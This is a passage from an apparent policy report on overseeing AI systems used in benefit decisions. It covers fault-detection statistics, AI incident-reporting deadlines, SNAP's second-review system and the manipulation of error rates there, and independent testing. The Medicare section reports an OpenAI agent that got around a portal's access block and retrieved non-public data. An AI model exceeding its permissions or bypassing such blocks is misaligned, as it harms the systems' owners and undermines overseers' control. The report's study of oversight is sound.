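The count is harder when cases have been open for different lengths of time. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, handles this. For each day after containment, the agency takes the cases still open and calculates the share that it corrects that day. Then:

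share still open after t days = product over days 1 to t of (1 − share corrected that day)

A case that has been open for ten days counts in the first ten factors and then drops out, so the method uses what the agency knows, which is that the case was still uncorrected after ten days. The method assumes that recent cases are about as hard to correct as older ones.

A median time to detection can only cover faults that someone has found. The agency can partly make up for this in its fault-injection tests by counting how many days' worth of claims go through before its usual checks raise an alarm.

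### How long an audit takes to reach a fault

The agency's monthly audit draws 400 claims after the month closes, so it can't find a fault that began on the 1st until the following month. If the agency spreads the 400 reviews over the month, reviewers see about 13 new decisions a day, and the audit draws its first affected claim after about a week on average. By then the fault has harmed about 250 people. In one case in 20, the wait is more than 22 days, by which time the fault has harmed about 750 people.

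The audit covers one claim in 250, so a fault harms an average of 250 people before it appears in the sample, however common the fault is. A fault that spoils 0.1% of claims takes about 75 days to appear, and one that spoils 10% takes less than a day. To halve the number of people harmed, the agency has to double the share of claims it audits.

Reviewers may also draw an affected claim without detecting the fault, because they already find an ordinary error every two or three days and the new one may look like any other. If they record the cause of each error, they might recognise a pattern at the second example, which they draw, on average, after 15 days and 500 affected people.

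### Control charts and cumulative sums

When reviewers can't recognise the cause, the agency has to rely on the number of errors. A control chart plots that number for each period and raises an alarm above a fixed limit, traditionally three standard deviations over the average:

limit = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

For 400 claims and the usual 3% error rate, the limit is 22.2 errors (the expected 12 plus a margin of 10.2), so 23 errors in a month raise an alarm. Chance alone would produce that many about once in 32 years. But the fault raises the error rate only to 4%, or 16 errors in an average audit, so the chart takes about 18 months to detect it.

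A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm adds up small excesses over several months. The agency picks a reference value between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, here 14, and updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's errors − 14)

Suppose five monthly audits find 17, 14, 19, 16 and 18 errors. None comes near 23, but the running total of errors above 14 per audit is 3, 3, 8, 10 and then 14. If the agency has set the alarm for this total at 14, it sounds in the fifth month.

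| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a rise from 3% to 4% | People harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 errors in one month | 32 years | 18 months | 18,000 |
| CUSUM total of 14 | about 33 years | about 7 months | 7,000 |
| 19 errors in one month | 2.4 years | 4 months | 4,000 |
| CUSUM total of 6 | about 2.3 years | about 3.4 months | 3,400 |

At the same rate of false alarms, the CUSUM alarm reacts faster than the other type, especially when false alarms must be rare. Both types react sooner if the agency accepts more false alarms. If checking one takes two reviewers a week, a false alarm every two years is a small burden compared with thousands more wrong refusals.

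The table assumes a steady 3% error rate in ordinary months, which doesn't hold when errors are correlated. In the agency's earlier audits, the variance of the monthly count was about five times what independent errors would produce. With that much variation, a limit of 23 would raise an alarm in roughly one month in ten even without a new fault. A limit three standard deviations above the average would be 35, which is too high to be useful for detecting a rise to 16.

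Alarms on each cluster work much better. Suppose the fault affects only one claim form, which accounts for 6,000 of the month's 100,000 claims, and raises the error rate on that form from 3% to almost 20%. If reviewers check 25 random claims on the form each week and raise an alarm at four errors, they detect the fault after about nine days on average, when it has harmed about 300 people. If errors on the form are normally independent, a false alarm occurs about once every three years.

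The agency doesn't know beforehand which form will fail. Watching ten forms this way takes 250 reviews a week and produces a false alarm about every 16 weeks. Raising the threshold to five errors reduces false alarms to one every 2.4 years but increases the average detection time from nine days to about 12.

The agency can detect some faults without reviewers by charting each form's daily refusal rate, using all claims instead of a sample. On a form with 200 claims a day and usually eight refusals, 33 extra refusals would stand out on the first day. But the rate can also jump because different people are applying, and a fault that causes equal numbers of wrong refusals and wrong approvals won't change the rate. A jump is a reason to open files, but the agency still needs reviewers to measure the errors.

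### Legal deadlines for serious incidents

Three laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to an authority. The table is based on the AI Act as given in the European Commission's *Article 73*, California's law as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the reporting rules of New York's RAISE Act as given in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

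| | AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What starts the clock | The provider or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of the incident | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
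| General limit | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter limits | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| In effect | Formally since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

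California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so its frontier-model rules exclude almost every operator. The AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents, but the deadline can run from the day the operator learns of one. If the benefits agency takes ten days to tell its provider, the provider may have only five days left to report.

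Like the Act's monitoring duty, Article 73 has little practical effect until December 2027. The European Commission's guidance on it was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September, with a reporting template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft. The draft does not address the separate duty of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents*.

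New York's limit is much stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a "reasonable belief" that one has happened is enough to trigger the deadline. Without that trigger, a developer could postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul had proposed California's rule, under which developers report only incidents that have definitely happened. State legislators secured the 72-hour limit and the "reasonable belief" trigger.

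The laws also cover only the worst events. California's "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Wrongly refusing benefits a thousand times wouldn't count. Under the AI Act, a fault that discriminated against claimants in breach of their fundamental rights could count as serious, but an ordinary wrong refusal probably wouldn't. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a legal analysis, warns that authorities will struggle to apply the threshold for "serious" uniformly.

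All three deadlines start when someone knows or suspects that something happened, so an operator that never looks for faults can't miss the deadlines. Overseers therefore need to know how long the operator took to detect each fault, as well as how long it then took to report it.

### Late submissions under the Digital Services Act

Platforms in the EU have a looser deadline, as they must file their statements of reasons in the Commission's database "without undue delay". Trujillo and colleagues measured the time between decision and submission in the second half of 2025. The median was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 for TikTok, compared with about one day for YouTube and practically zero for LinkedIn and Snapchat. These figures cover all moderation decisions, right or wrong, so they measure how soon outsiders can start looking for errors.

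X submitted almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period and then spread the backlog over the remaining months. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. Pinterest stopped submitting for 16 days in October but caught up within a week. The medians appear to summarise daily averages, so a day with ten statements would count as much as a day with a million.

Missing statements are a bigger problem than late ones. X's transparency report lists 20.9 million actions that X took on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contains no statements for them. X's median of 30.9 days therefore describes only about 218,000 statements. If the missing ones counted as open cases, X would have no median yet. LinkedIn received the top score for timeliness, but the database has statements for only about 150,000 of the 4 million such actions LinkedIn reported. Trujillo and colleagues note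 that the platforms' reported counts should in principle match those in the database.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI ran the agent itself, so it was both provider and operator. The injured party was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November.

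| Canberra time, 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | At most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 4 |
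| 19 September | The minister's team informs the prime minister's office | 4 |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. When the portal blocked its access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the block. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

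OpenAI detected the breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July led it to search its old records, which covered billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October the company was spending over $500,000 a day on the search and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered it without the email.

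An operator should record both when it sends a notice and when the overseer's responsible staff acknowledge it, because a notice can arrive well before those staff know about it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that his government heard nothing until 10 September. OpenAI had already written to an inbox for security tips from the public, but the message went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it was sent.

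If both limits had run from 12 August, New York's 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, and California's 15-day limit by 27 August. Either limit would have brought the notice forward by at least two weeks without shortening the 54 days before 12 August. The breach probably wouldn't have qualified as a critical safety incident in California, though, because nobody died or was injured and the potential harm was far from catastrophic.

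On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident but did not release the review's findings. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It creates no rule and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, although some news reports presented it as a new duty. Disclosure remains voluntary until a law passes, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in parliament, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027.

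### Whether short deadlines produce poor reports

OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. This is the usual objection to short deadlines. An operator that has to report within 72 hours may not know the cause or the number of people affected, and may give the overseer wrong figures or too many suspicions that prove unfounded.

The Medicare case gives the objection limited support. Services Australia needed to know how the agent got in so it could close the gap, and OpenAI's email explained that in a few sentences. The agency didn't need a full account of every file. Kwon himself told the hearing that it is better to inform those affected "even with partial information".

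Staged reporting is the practical answer. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report followed by a complete one, and California and New York let developers amend their reports. For the faulty update in March, the benefits agency could proceed like this:

| Report | Contents |
|---|---|
| 12 March, 3 days after detection | Update installed on 1 March; some wrong refusals found; about 37,000 claims exposed so far; number harmed unknown |
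| 24 March, 15 days after detection | Old version restored on 13 March; in a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 refusals since the update, 40 wrong because of it; about 300 to 520 people affected |
| After 30 April | Cause explained; 400 people affected; all of them paid |

The estimate changes a great deal between the reports, but none of them is wrong, because the first presents its figure as the number of claims exposed, not the number of people harmed. An overseer that punishes operators for revising early figures will teach them to delay reporting. Australia may instead encourage prompt reporting. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

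Even with staged reporting, false alarms create work for the inspectorate. If four out of five early suspicions come to nothing, it receives five notices for every real fault and needs staff to read them. Notices protect nobody if they go unread, as happened with the public inbox in Canberra. A one-page first report and a named contact at the inspectorate both help.

Operators can also miss generous deadlines. Services Australia has 30 days by law to assess a suspected personal data breach. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit finding that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* says the agency reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after becoming aware of them, so the median delay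 was at least 50 days. These were privacy breaches rather than AI errors, but an overseer would need the same kinds of figures to check whether an operator meets its deadlines for AI faults.

None of the three laws sets a deadline for operators to correct past cases. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate "without delay" and take corrective action, while the reporting rules in California and New York require only the report. The inspectorate could set its own limit, such as requiring the agency to correct 90% of affected claims within 30 days of containment and list every claim still open after that. The agency should save a copy of the faulty version before repairing it, because Article 73 forbids the provider to alter a system during its investigation in ways that could hide the cause, unless it informs the authorities first.

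## Second reviews of the operator's own audit

The benefits agency's reported error rate depends on the judgement of its own reviewers, and the agency looks better when they find fewer errors. The inspectorate can check their work with a second review, in which its own staff re-examine some of the claims the agency has already audited. It then uses the differences between the two sets of judgements to correct the agency's figure.

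The US food-benefit programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), has worked this way for decades. State agencies decide which households qualify and how much they receive, and the federal government has so far paid for the benefits. SNAP's quality-control system checks their decisions rather than an AI's, but each state is in the same position as the benefits agency because it audits itself and money depends on the result.

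### From the state's sample to the official rate

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Reporting System* sets out the procedure. Each state submits a sampling plan to the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that oversees SNAP. Every month, the state draws a random sample of households that received benefits. A large state reviews at least 2,400 a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to challenge its error rate on the grounds that the sample was small. It can't replace a sampled household that is hard to review.

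The state's reviewers must not have taken part in the original decision. They read the file, interview the household and check facts such as wages with third parties. A payment counts as wrong if it was too high or too low by more than a set amount, which was $58 in fiscal 2026. The state reports its finding on every sampled case, usually within 115 days of the end of the sample month.

FNS then draws its own subsample from the completed cases, about 400 a year for a large state, and reviews those cases again. A state that disputes a federal finding has 20 days to ask for arbitration. The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them. In an example from FRAC (2026), a US anti-hunger group, a state that overpays $500,000 and underpays $100,000 out of $10 million has an error rate of 6%, not 4%.

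### The regression estimate

FNS combines the two reviews with a formula that, in simple form, is:

corrected rate = overseer's rate in the subsample + b × (operator's rate in the full sample − operator's rate in the subsample)

SNAP applies the formula to dollars per household, but it works equally well for counts of errors. The coefficient b is the slope of a regression of the overseer's findings on the operator's, so it measures how much the overseer's finding changes, on average, when the operator's changes by one unit. The formula has the same form as PPI++, with the operator's reviewers in place of the AI judge.

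Suppose the benefits agency audits 1,600 random claims, and its reviewers miss a quarter of the errors. They mark 36 claims as wrong, or 2.25%. The inspectorate re-examines 400 of the 1,600 and finds 16 errors, of which the agency had marked 12. Every claim that the agency marked as wrong was wrong, as were four of the 388 others, or about 1%. The slope b is therefore 0.99, and the corrected rate is:

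4% + 0.99 × (2.25% − 3%) = 3.3%

By chance, the subsample had a higher error rate than the full sample (the agency's reviewers marked 3% of it as wrong), so the formula lowers the inspectorate's 4% figure. The 95% margin of error is about ±1.2 percentage points, compared with ±1.9 for the inspectorate's 400 reviews alone. The agency's audit, though flawed, makes those 400 reviews as informative as about 800.

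The formula can correct for reviewers who miss errors everywhere, but it fails if they are more careful when they expect a check. Suppose the agency knows in advance which 400 claims the inspectorate will examine. Its reviewers mark all 12 errors in those claims but only half of the 36 errors in the other 1,200. The inspectorate agrees with every judgement it checks, so the formula gives an error rate of 1.9% instead of the true 3%. FNS avoids this problem by choosing its subsample from cases that the state has already completed.

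### How states lowered their reported rates

Between 2004 and 2015, FNS paid states over $220 million in bonuses for low or improving error rates and charged almost $27 million in penalties for high ones. In September 2015, the USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published an audit of eight states. In all eight, consultants or "error review committees" had worked to reduce the errors the state reported rather than the errors it made.

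When reviewers found a wrong payment, they looked for facts that would offset it. In one case, a reviewer averaged a household's income over more pay cheques, which reduced the error from $91 to $74. In another, a consultant suggested averaging child support over a longer period and asking the household about child-care costs it had not reported, which reduced the overpayment from $164 to $84. Federal policy prohibited this kind of search, and reviewers did not search in the same way for errors in cases that looked correct. One consultant taught them not to accept an error until "every opportunity to arrive at a correct case disposition has been explored".

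Error review committees are supposed to study errors so that the state can prevent them. Seven of the eight states used them to change the findings on individual cases before reporting to FNS. One committee examined 53 error cases and reduced or removed the error in 16, which lowered the state's rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. The inspector general also describes a state whose reviewers had lowered its rate from 3.86% to 3.45% by similar means. This appears to be the same state, since the 3.45% figures match. If so, the two steps together lowered its error rate by about a quarter.

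Rechecking only the cases marked as errors lowers the reported error rate even if every change is right. Suppose the agency's reviewers miss 12 of the 48 real errors in their 1,600 claims and wrongly mark 12 correct decisions as errors. These mistakes cancel out, and the agency would report 48 errors, or 3%. If a committee re-examines only those 48 claims and correctly clears the 12 false alarms, the agency will report 36 errors, or 2.25%, because nobody has looked for the 12 that the reviewers missed.

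In seven of the states, the error rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before the state hired a consultant and the year after. FNS objected that the audit had not examined other possible causes. The inspector general replied that it had found no evidence that training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops. States may also have hired consultants after a year in which the error rate was high by chance, and it would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Chance might explain Nebraska's drop from 5.60% to 4.45%, but it is unlikely to explain Wisconsin's drop from 7.38% to 1.11%.

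### Why the federal reviewers missed it

Federal reviewers relied on the documents that states chose to send. The inspector general checked 60 federal reviews and found that none was fully independent and 27 were deficient. In ten, the federal reviewer had accepted an incorrect state finding. For example, one state recorded a woman's income as $1,751 a month, although its own documents showed that her uncle gave her another $350 to $500.

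Regression cannot correct for errors that both reviewers miss. If the inspectorate in the invented example had worked from the same incomplete files and found only the agency's 12 errors, the corrected rate would have been 2.25%, the same as the agency's own rate.

FNS complained that the inspector general had examined only 60 of the 3,167 federal reviews, fewer than 2%. But, as in the agency's own audits, the percentage reviewed has little effect on the estimate's precision. If the 60 were a simple random sample, the 95% interval for the share of deficient reviews would run from about 33% to 58%.

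The inspector general wanted FNS to consider having federal staff or an outside body do all the reviews instead of the states, but SNAP still uses both stages. A National Academy panel had recommended a fully federal system in 1987. FNS cited a 1989 Urban Institute study, which found no strong evidence that error rates would differ and put the extra federal cost at 16%. That study predates the states' use of consultants, so it can't show that the two-stage system resists manipulation. The cost argument is stronger, because in the invented example an inspectorate that ignored the agency's audit would need about twice as many reviews of its own for the same precision.

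### Two years without a national rate

FNS had begun its own investigation in 2014. It inspected eight states in 2015 and found biased practices in all of them, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, a 2016 internal memo. In Virginia and Montana, managers had told staff to break federal rules, and Alaska had destroyed records.

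USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports that the final count of state agencies with unreliable data was 42 of 53. FNS published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. The next rate it published, for 2017, was 6.3%, up from 3.66% for 2014. USDA (2018) attributed most of the increase to better measurement. If the true rate was already 6.3% in 2014, that year's published figure would have captured less than 60% of the errors.

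The lowest error rates were among the least trustworthy. Agri-Pulse, a farm-policy news outlet, reports that eight states had error rates of 1.16% or less in 2014. Seven had been clients of one firm, Osnes Consulting, and USDA later found problems in all eight. An overseer that inspects only operators with high error rates would have missed those problems.

The audit led to an investigation under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of false statements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Virginia admitted that its methods reported errors as correct or removed them from the sample, and that its reviewers had not wanted to use those methods. By the time Louisiana settled, the department had recovered over $36 million from Osnes Consulting and five states. Two more settlements, announced in the department's *Florida Department of Children and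 Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million* and *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*, bring the total to over $60 million.

The rules are now stricter. FNS has the right to access states' records and computer systems remotely, so it no longer has to rely on documents that states select. A state must give FNS 24 hours' notice before talking to a contractor about an individual sampled case, and federal staff may join the conversation. FNS must also inspect at least two states' quality-control systems a year where practicable. At that minimum, inspecting all 53 agencies would take more than 26 years.

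### A charge that depends on one estimate

A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, makes high error rates more expensive for states. From October 2027, states must pay up to 15% of SNAP benefits, depending on their error rate. For the first year, each state can use its rate for 2025 or 2026. After that, the charge depends on the rate from three years earlier. States with rates of 13.33% or more get an exemption of up to two years. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026), which argues that states should bear the consequences of their waste.

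In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, Brookings Institution economists Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) calculated how much of the charge depends on which households happen to be sampled. They treated each state's 2023 rate as the true one and calculated where a new sample would put it. The average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval spans about 4.4 points, while the two middle payment bands are each two points wide.

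| State | Rate in 2023 | Chance of paying nothing | Paying 5% (rate of 6–7.99%) | Paying 10% (rate of 8–9.99%) | Paying 15% (rate of 10% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 7.27% | 9.1% | 68.8% | 21.9% | 0.2% |
| Colorado | 8.61% | 1.4% | 29.0% | 57.4% | 12.1% |
| Arkansas | 9.57% | 0.3% | 10.7% | 52.2% | 36.7% |
| Illinois | 9.91% | under 0.1% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 46.4% |

States pay nothing if their error rate is below 6% or, for now, at least 13.33%. California's rate was close to 13.33%, so a slightly higher one would have benefited the state. It had a 52% chance of paying nothing and a 48% chance of paying 15%, or over $2 billion.

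A state can also come in under 6% by chance. With a standard error of 1.1 points, a state whose true rate is 6.5% has about a one-in-three chance of an estimate below 6%, and a state at 5.5% has about the same chance of an estimate above it. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* credits staff diligence for the state's 5.9%. That may be right, but one sample so close to 6% can't establish it.

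Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the charge, and they describe their calculation as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Their arithmetic is sound, but they overstate the role of chance when they call a state's payment share "largely random". They count five states whose error rates stayed below 6% every year from 2022 to 2025, which is unlikely to be luck. Chance matters most for states near a threshold.

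SNAP's older penalty, which remains in force, allows for uncertainty. A state is liable only if, for at least the second year in a row, there is a 95% probability that its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. The penalty also rises gradually, because it is 10% of benefits multiplied by the error rate's excess over 6%. A state that pays $1 billion in benefits with an error rate of 12% would owe $6 million under the old rule and $150 million under the new one. If its rate rose from 9.99% to 10%, the old penalty would rise by $10,000 and the new charge by $50 million.

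### Second reviews for AI operators

The inspectorate itself should draw the agency's 1,600 claims from the full case log, then choose its own 400 only after the agency has filed all its judgements. It should also retrieve the evidence for those 400 claims directly. Otherwise, it could repeat the federal reviewers' mistake of trusting a file that the operator had prepared.

Each of the agency's reviewers should send a first judgement to the inspectorate before any manager or colleague sees it, and the agency should have no way to alter that record. To correct a mistake, the agency should have to file the new judgement beside the old one and give a reason. If a committee changed 16 judgements from "error" to "correct" and none from "correct" to "error", the inspectorate would see the pattern at once. In the SNAP audit, the earlier findings became known only because two states had kept notes.

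If the agency rechecks the 36 claims marked as wrong, it also has to recheck the other 1,564 just as carefully. If that takes too long, it can recheck a random tenth of the 1,564 and count each missed error it finds as ten.

Missing files need the same care, because an agency can lower its reported error rate by dropping difficult cases. SNAP raises a state's error rate if the state completes less than 98% of its required reviews, but only by twice the missing share multiplied by the standard error. If a tenth of the reviews are missing and the standard error is one percentage point, the increase is 0.2 points. Federal staff also estimate the errors in incomplete cases, according to Bauer and Schanzenbach, but the inspectorate would do better to examine some of the missing claims itself.

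Reviewers can also provide evidence. Quality-control staff in three of the eight audited states objected to the consultants' practices, and complaints from state employees helped the investigation in Virginia. A confidential line to the inspectorate would let an AI operator's reviewers report such pressure sooner.

Any penalty should take account of the interval around the corrected rate. If that interval includes the inspectorate's limit, the inspectorate could require a larger audit before it imposes a fine. However, if operators are fined only when the whole interval is above the limit, they benefit from small, imprecise samples, so the overseer has to set a minimum sample size. Averaging estimates from several periods also reduces the standard error. For three years of independent SNAP estimates, it would fall from 1.1 points to about 0.64.

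The penalty should also cover every kind of error that matters. SNAP's payment error rate leaves out households that a state wrongly refused. States review refusals in a separate sample, but the new charge doesn't depend on that result. If the benefits agency paid a fine only for wrong payments, it could save money by refusing more of the doubtful claims, and the 1,000 entitled people it already refuses each month would not affect the fine.

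### Where the comparison with SNAP fails

SNAP reviewers apply detailed rules on income and household size, but even these leave room for dispute. FRAC reports that in 2022 USDA began to count some paperwork faults as payment errors. A case can now count as an error because a landlord's form lacks a phone number, even if the household received the right amount. Changes like this make it hard to compare the 2025 rate of 10.62% with the rates of a decade earlier.

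Many AI systems do tasks that have no such rulebook, such as summarising medical notes or moderating satire. The overseer's reviewers may then disagree with the operator's because the standard is unclear, not because the operator missed an error. The regression formula always counts the overseer's judgement as correct. In the invented example, the inspectorate found four errors that the agency had not marked. If a neutral panel sided with the agency on two of them, the corrected rate would fall from 3.3% to 2.8%. If it sided with the agency on all four, the rate would fall to 2.25%. Here too, the overseer should publish the range.

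SNAP reviewers can also interview the household about facts missing from the file. A chatbot's user may be anonymous, or the operator may have deleted the conversation, which leaves the second reviewer with little more than the operator's own record. But an operator that uses an AI judge for its first review allows a check that SNAP lacks. If the judge reliably gives the same answers when rerun, the inspectorate can run it on all 100,000 claims and confirm that nobody changed the results.

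A yearly rate also suits state agencies better than AI systems. SNAP's fiscal year ends in September, and FNS publishes the error rates the following June. By then, an AI provider may have replaced the system several times. If the inspectorate spread its 400 reviews over the year, it would have only about 33 a month, too few to judge any single version. It too would need extra reviews after each major update.

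## How independent testing is arranged

A second review covers claims the agency has already decided and audited. An independent test can also give the system new claims, including rare kinds, before a new version starts deciding real claims. Someone outside the agency and its provider runs the test and scores the answers. Whether the result deserves more trust than the agency's own figure depends largely on terms the parties agree on beforehand.

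### The terms of a test

Suppose the benefits agency in the invented example must have its system tested on 1,000 claims with known answers. If the agency chooses and pays the laboratory, the laboratory knows it could lose next year's contract by reporting a harsh result.

If the agency controls publication, it can bias the published figure even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose four laboratories each test the system on 1,000 claims, and the agency publishes only the lowest error rate. With a true rate of 3%, the published rate would average about 2.4%. The inspectorate can prevent this by requiring every test to be registered before it starts and letting the laboratory publish without the agency's consent. The agency should still see a draft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable AI models,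 would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

If the laboratory can only submit claims and read the decisions, it can count errors but can't tell whether the prompt or the wage data caused them. To find the cause, it needs logs, the version history and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the depth of access to the risk and to the confidence sought. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the company.

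The laboratory or the inspectorate should write the test claims, because the agency could pick claims that its system handles well. The claims must stay secret from both the agency and the provider, because an agency that recognises them can pass them to its best caseworkers. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a test environment that the company can't watch. The laboratory can check for leaks by mixing claims from earlier tests with new ones of equal difficulty. If the system gets 1% of 500 old claims wrong and 4% of 500 new ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

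The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens after a bad result, because otherwise the agency can ignore it. For example, if wrong refusals exceed a set limit, the agency might have a week to start sending all refusals to caseworkers, and the laboratory would test the repaired version on fresh claims.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a tester comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

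The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year (about $900 at the time).
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
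- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, and the gap between the first two rows is due to false reporting.

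| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors also tended to report readings just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit under that system, less than the required measurements would usually have cost, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

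Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The reform therefore didn't work by attracting more honest firms.

It is less clear which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all four. Reported pollution at those plants jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors still need the plant's business, a reputation for leniency helps them even when their work is back-checked, and assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. That seems to me a plausible reading of the incentives, though the experiment can't confirm it.

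Six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters had cut back. A few very dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so other plants had less reason to cut pollution in response to a more truthful report.

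Testing an AI system leaves more room for judgement than measuring pollution with a gas meter, because experts can disagree about the right decision on a claim. But AI test results are easier to check with a second test, because another laboratory can run the same claims on the same version of the system, whereas pollution can change in the days between two visits.

### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Usual selection and payment | Advantage | Weakness |
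|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the operator | The operator does both | Quick to arrange | A harsh result may cost the tester its client |
| Assigned by an overseer | The overseer selects; operators pay into a pool | The operator can't replace a strict tester | The overseer needs enough testers to choose from |
| Government body | The state does both | Can have legal powers and report in public | May lack staff or face political pressure |
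| Embedded in the company | Depends on the agreement | Sees changes as they happen | May grow close to the staff it checks |

Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of that claim, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. An embedded tester works beside the company's staff every day, so regular rotation and an outside employer matter more than they did for the Gujarat auditors.

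### Canada's test calls

A government body can test answers directly, as the Office of the Auditor General of Canada did for *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Between February and May 2025, its auditors made 167 calls to the agency's enquiry lines and asked general tax questions, up to five in total. They also assessed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 for each subject.

| Share of answers that were accurate | Auditors' own calls | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, questions about an account |
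|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

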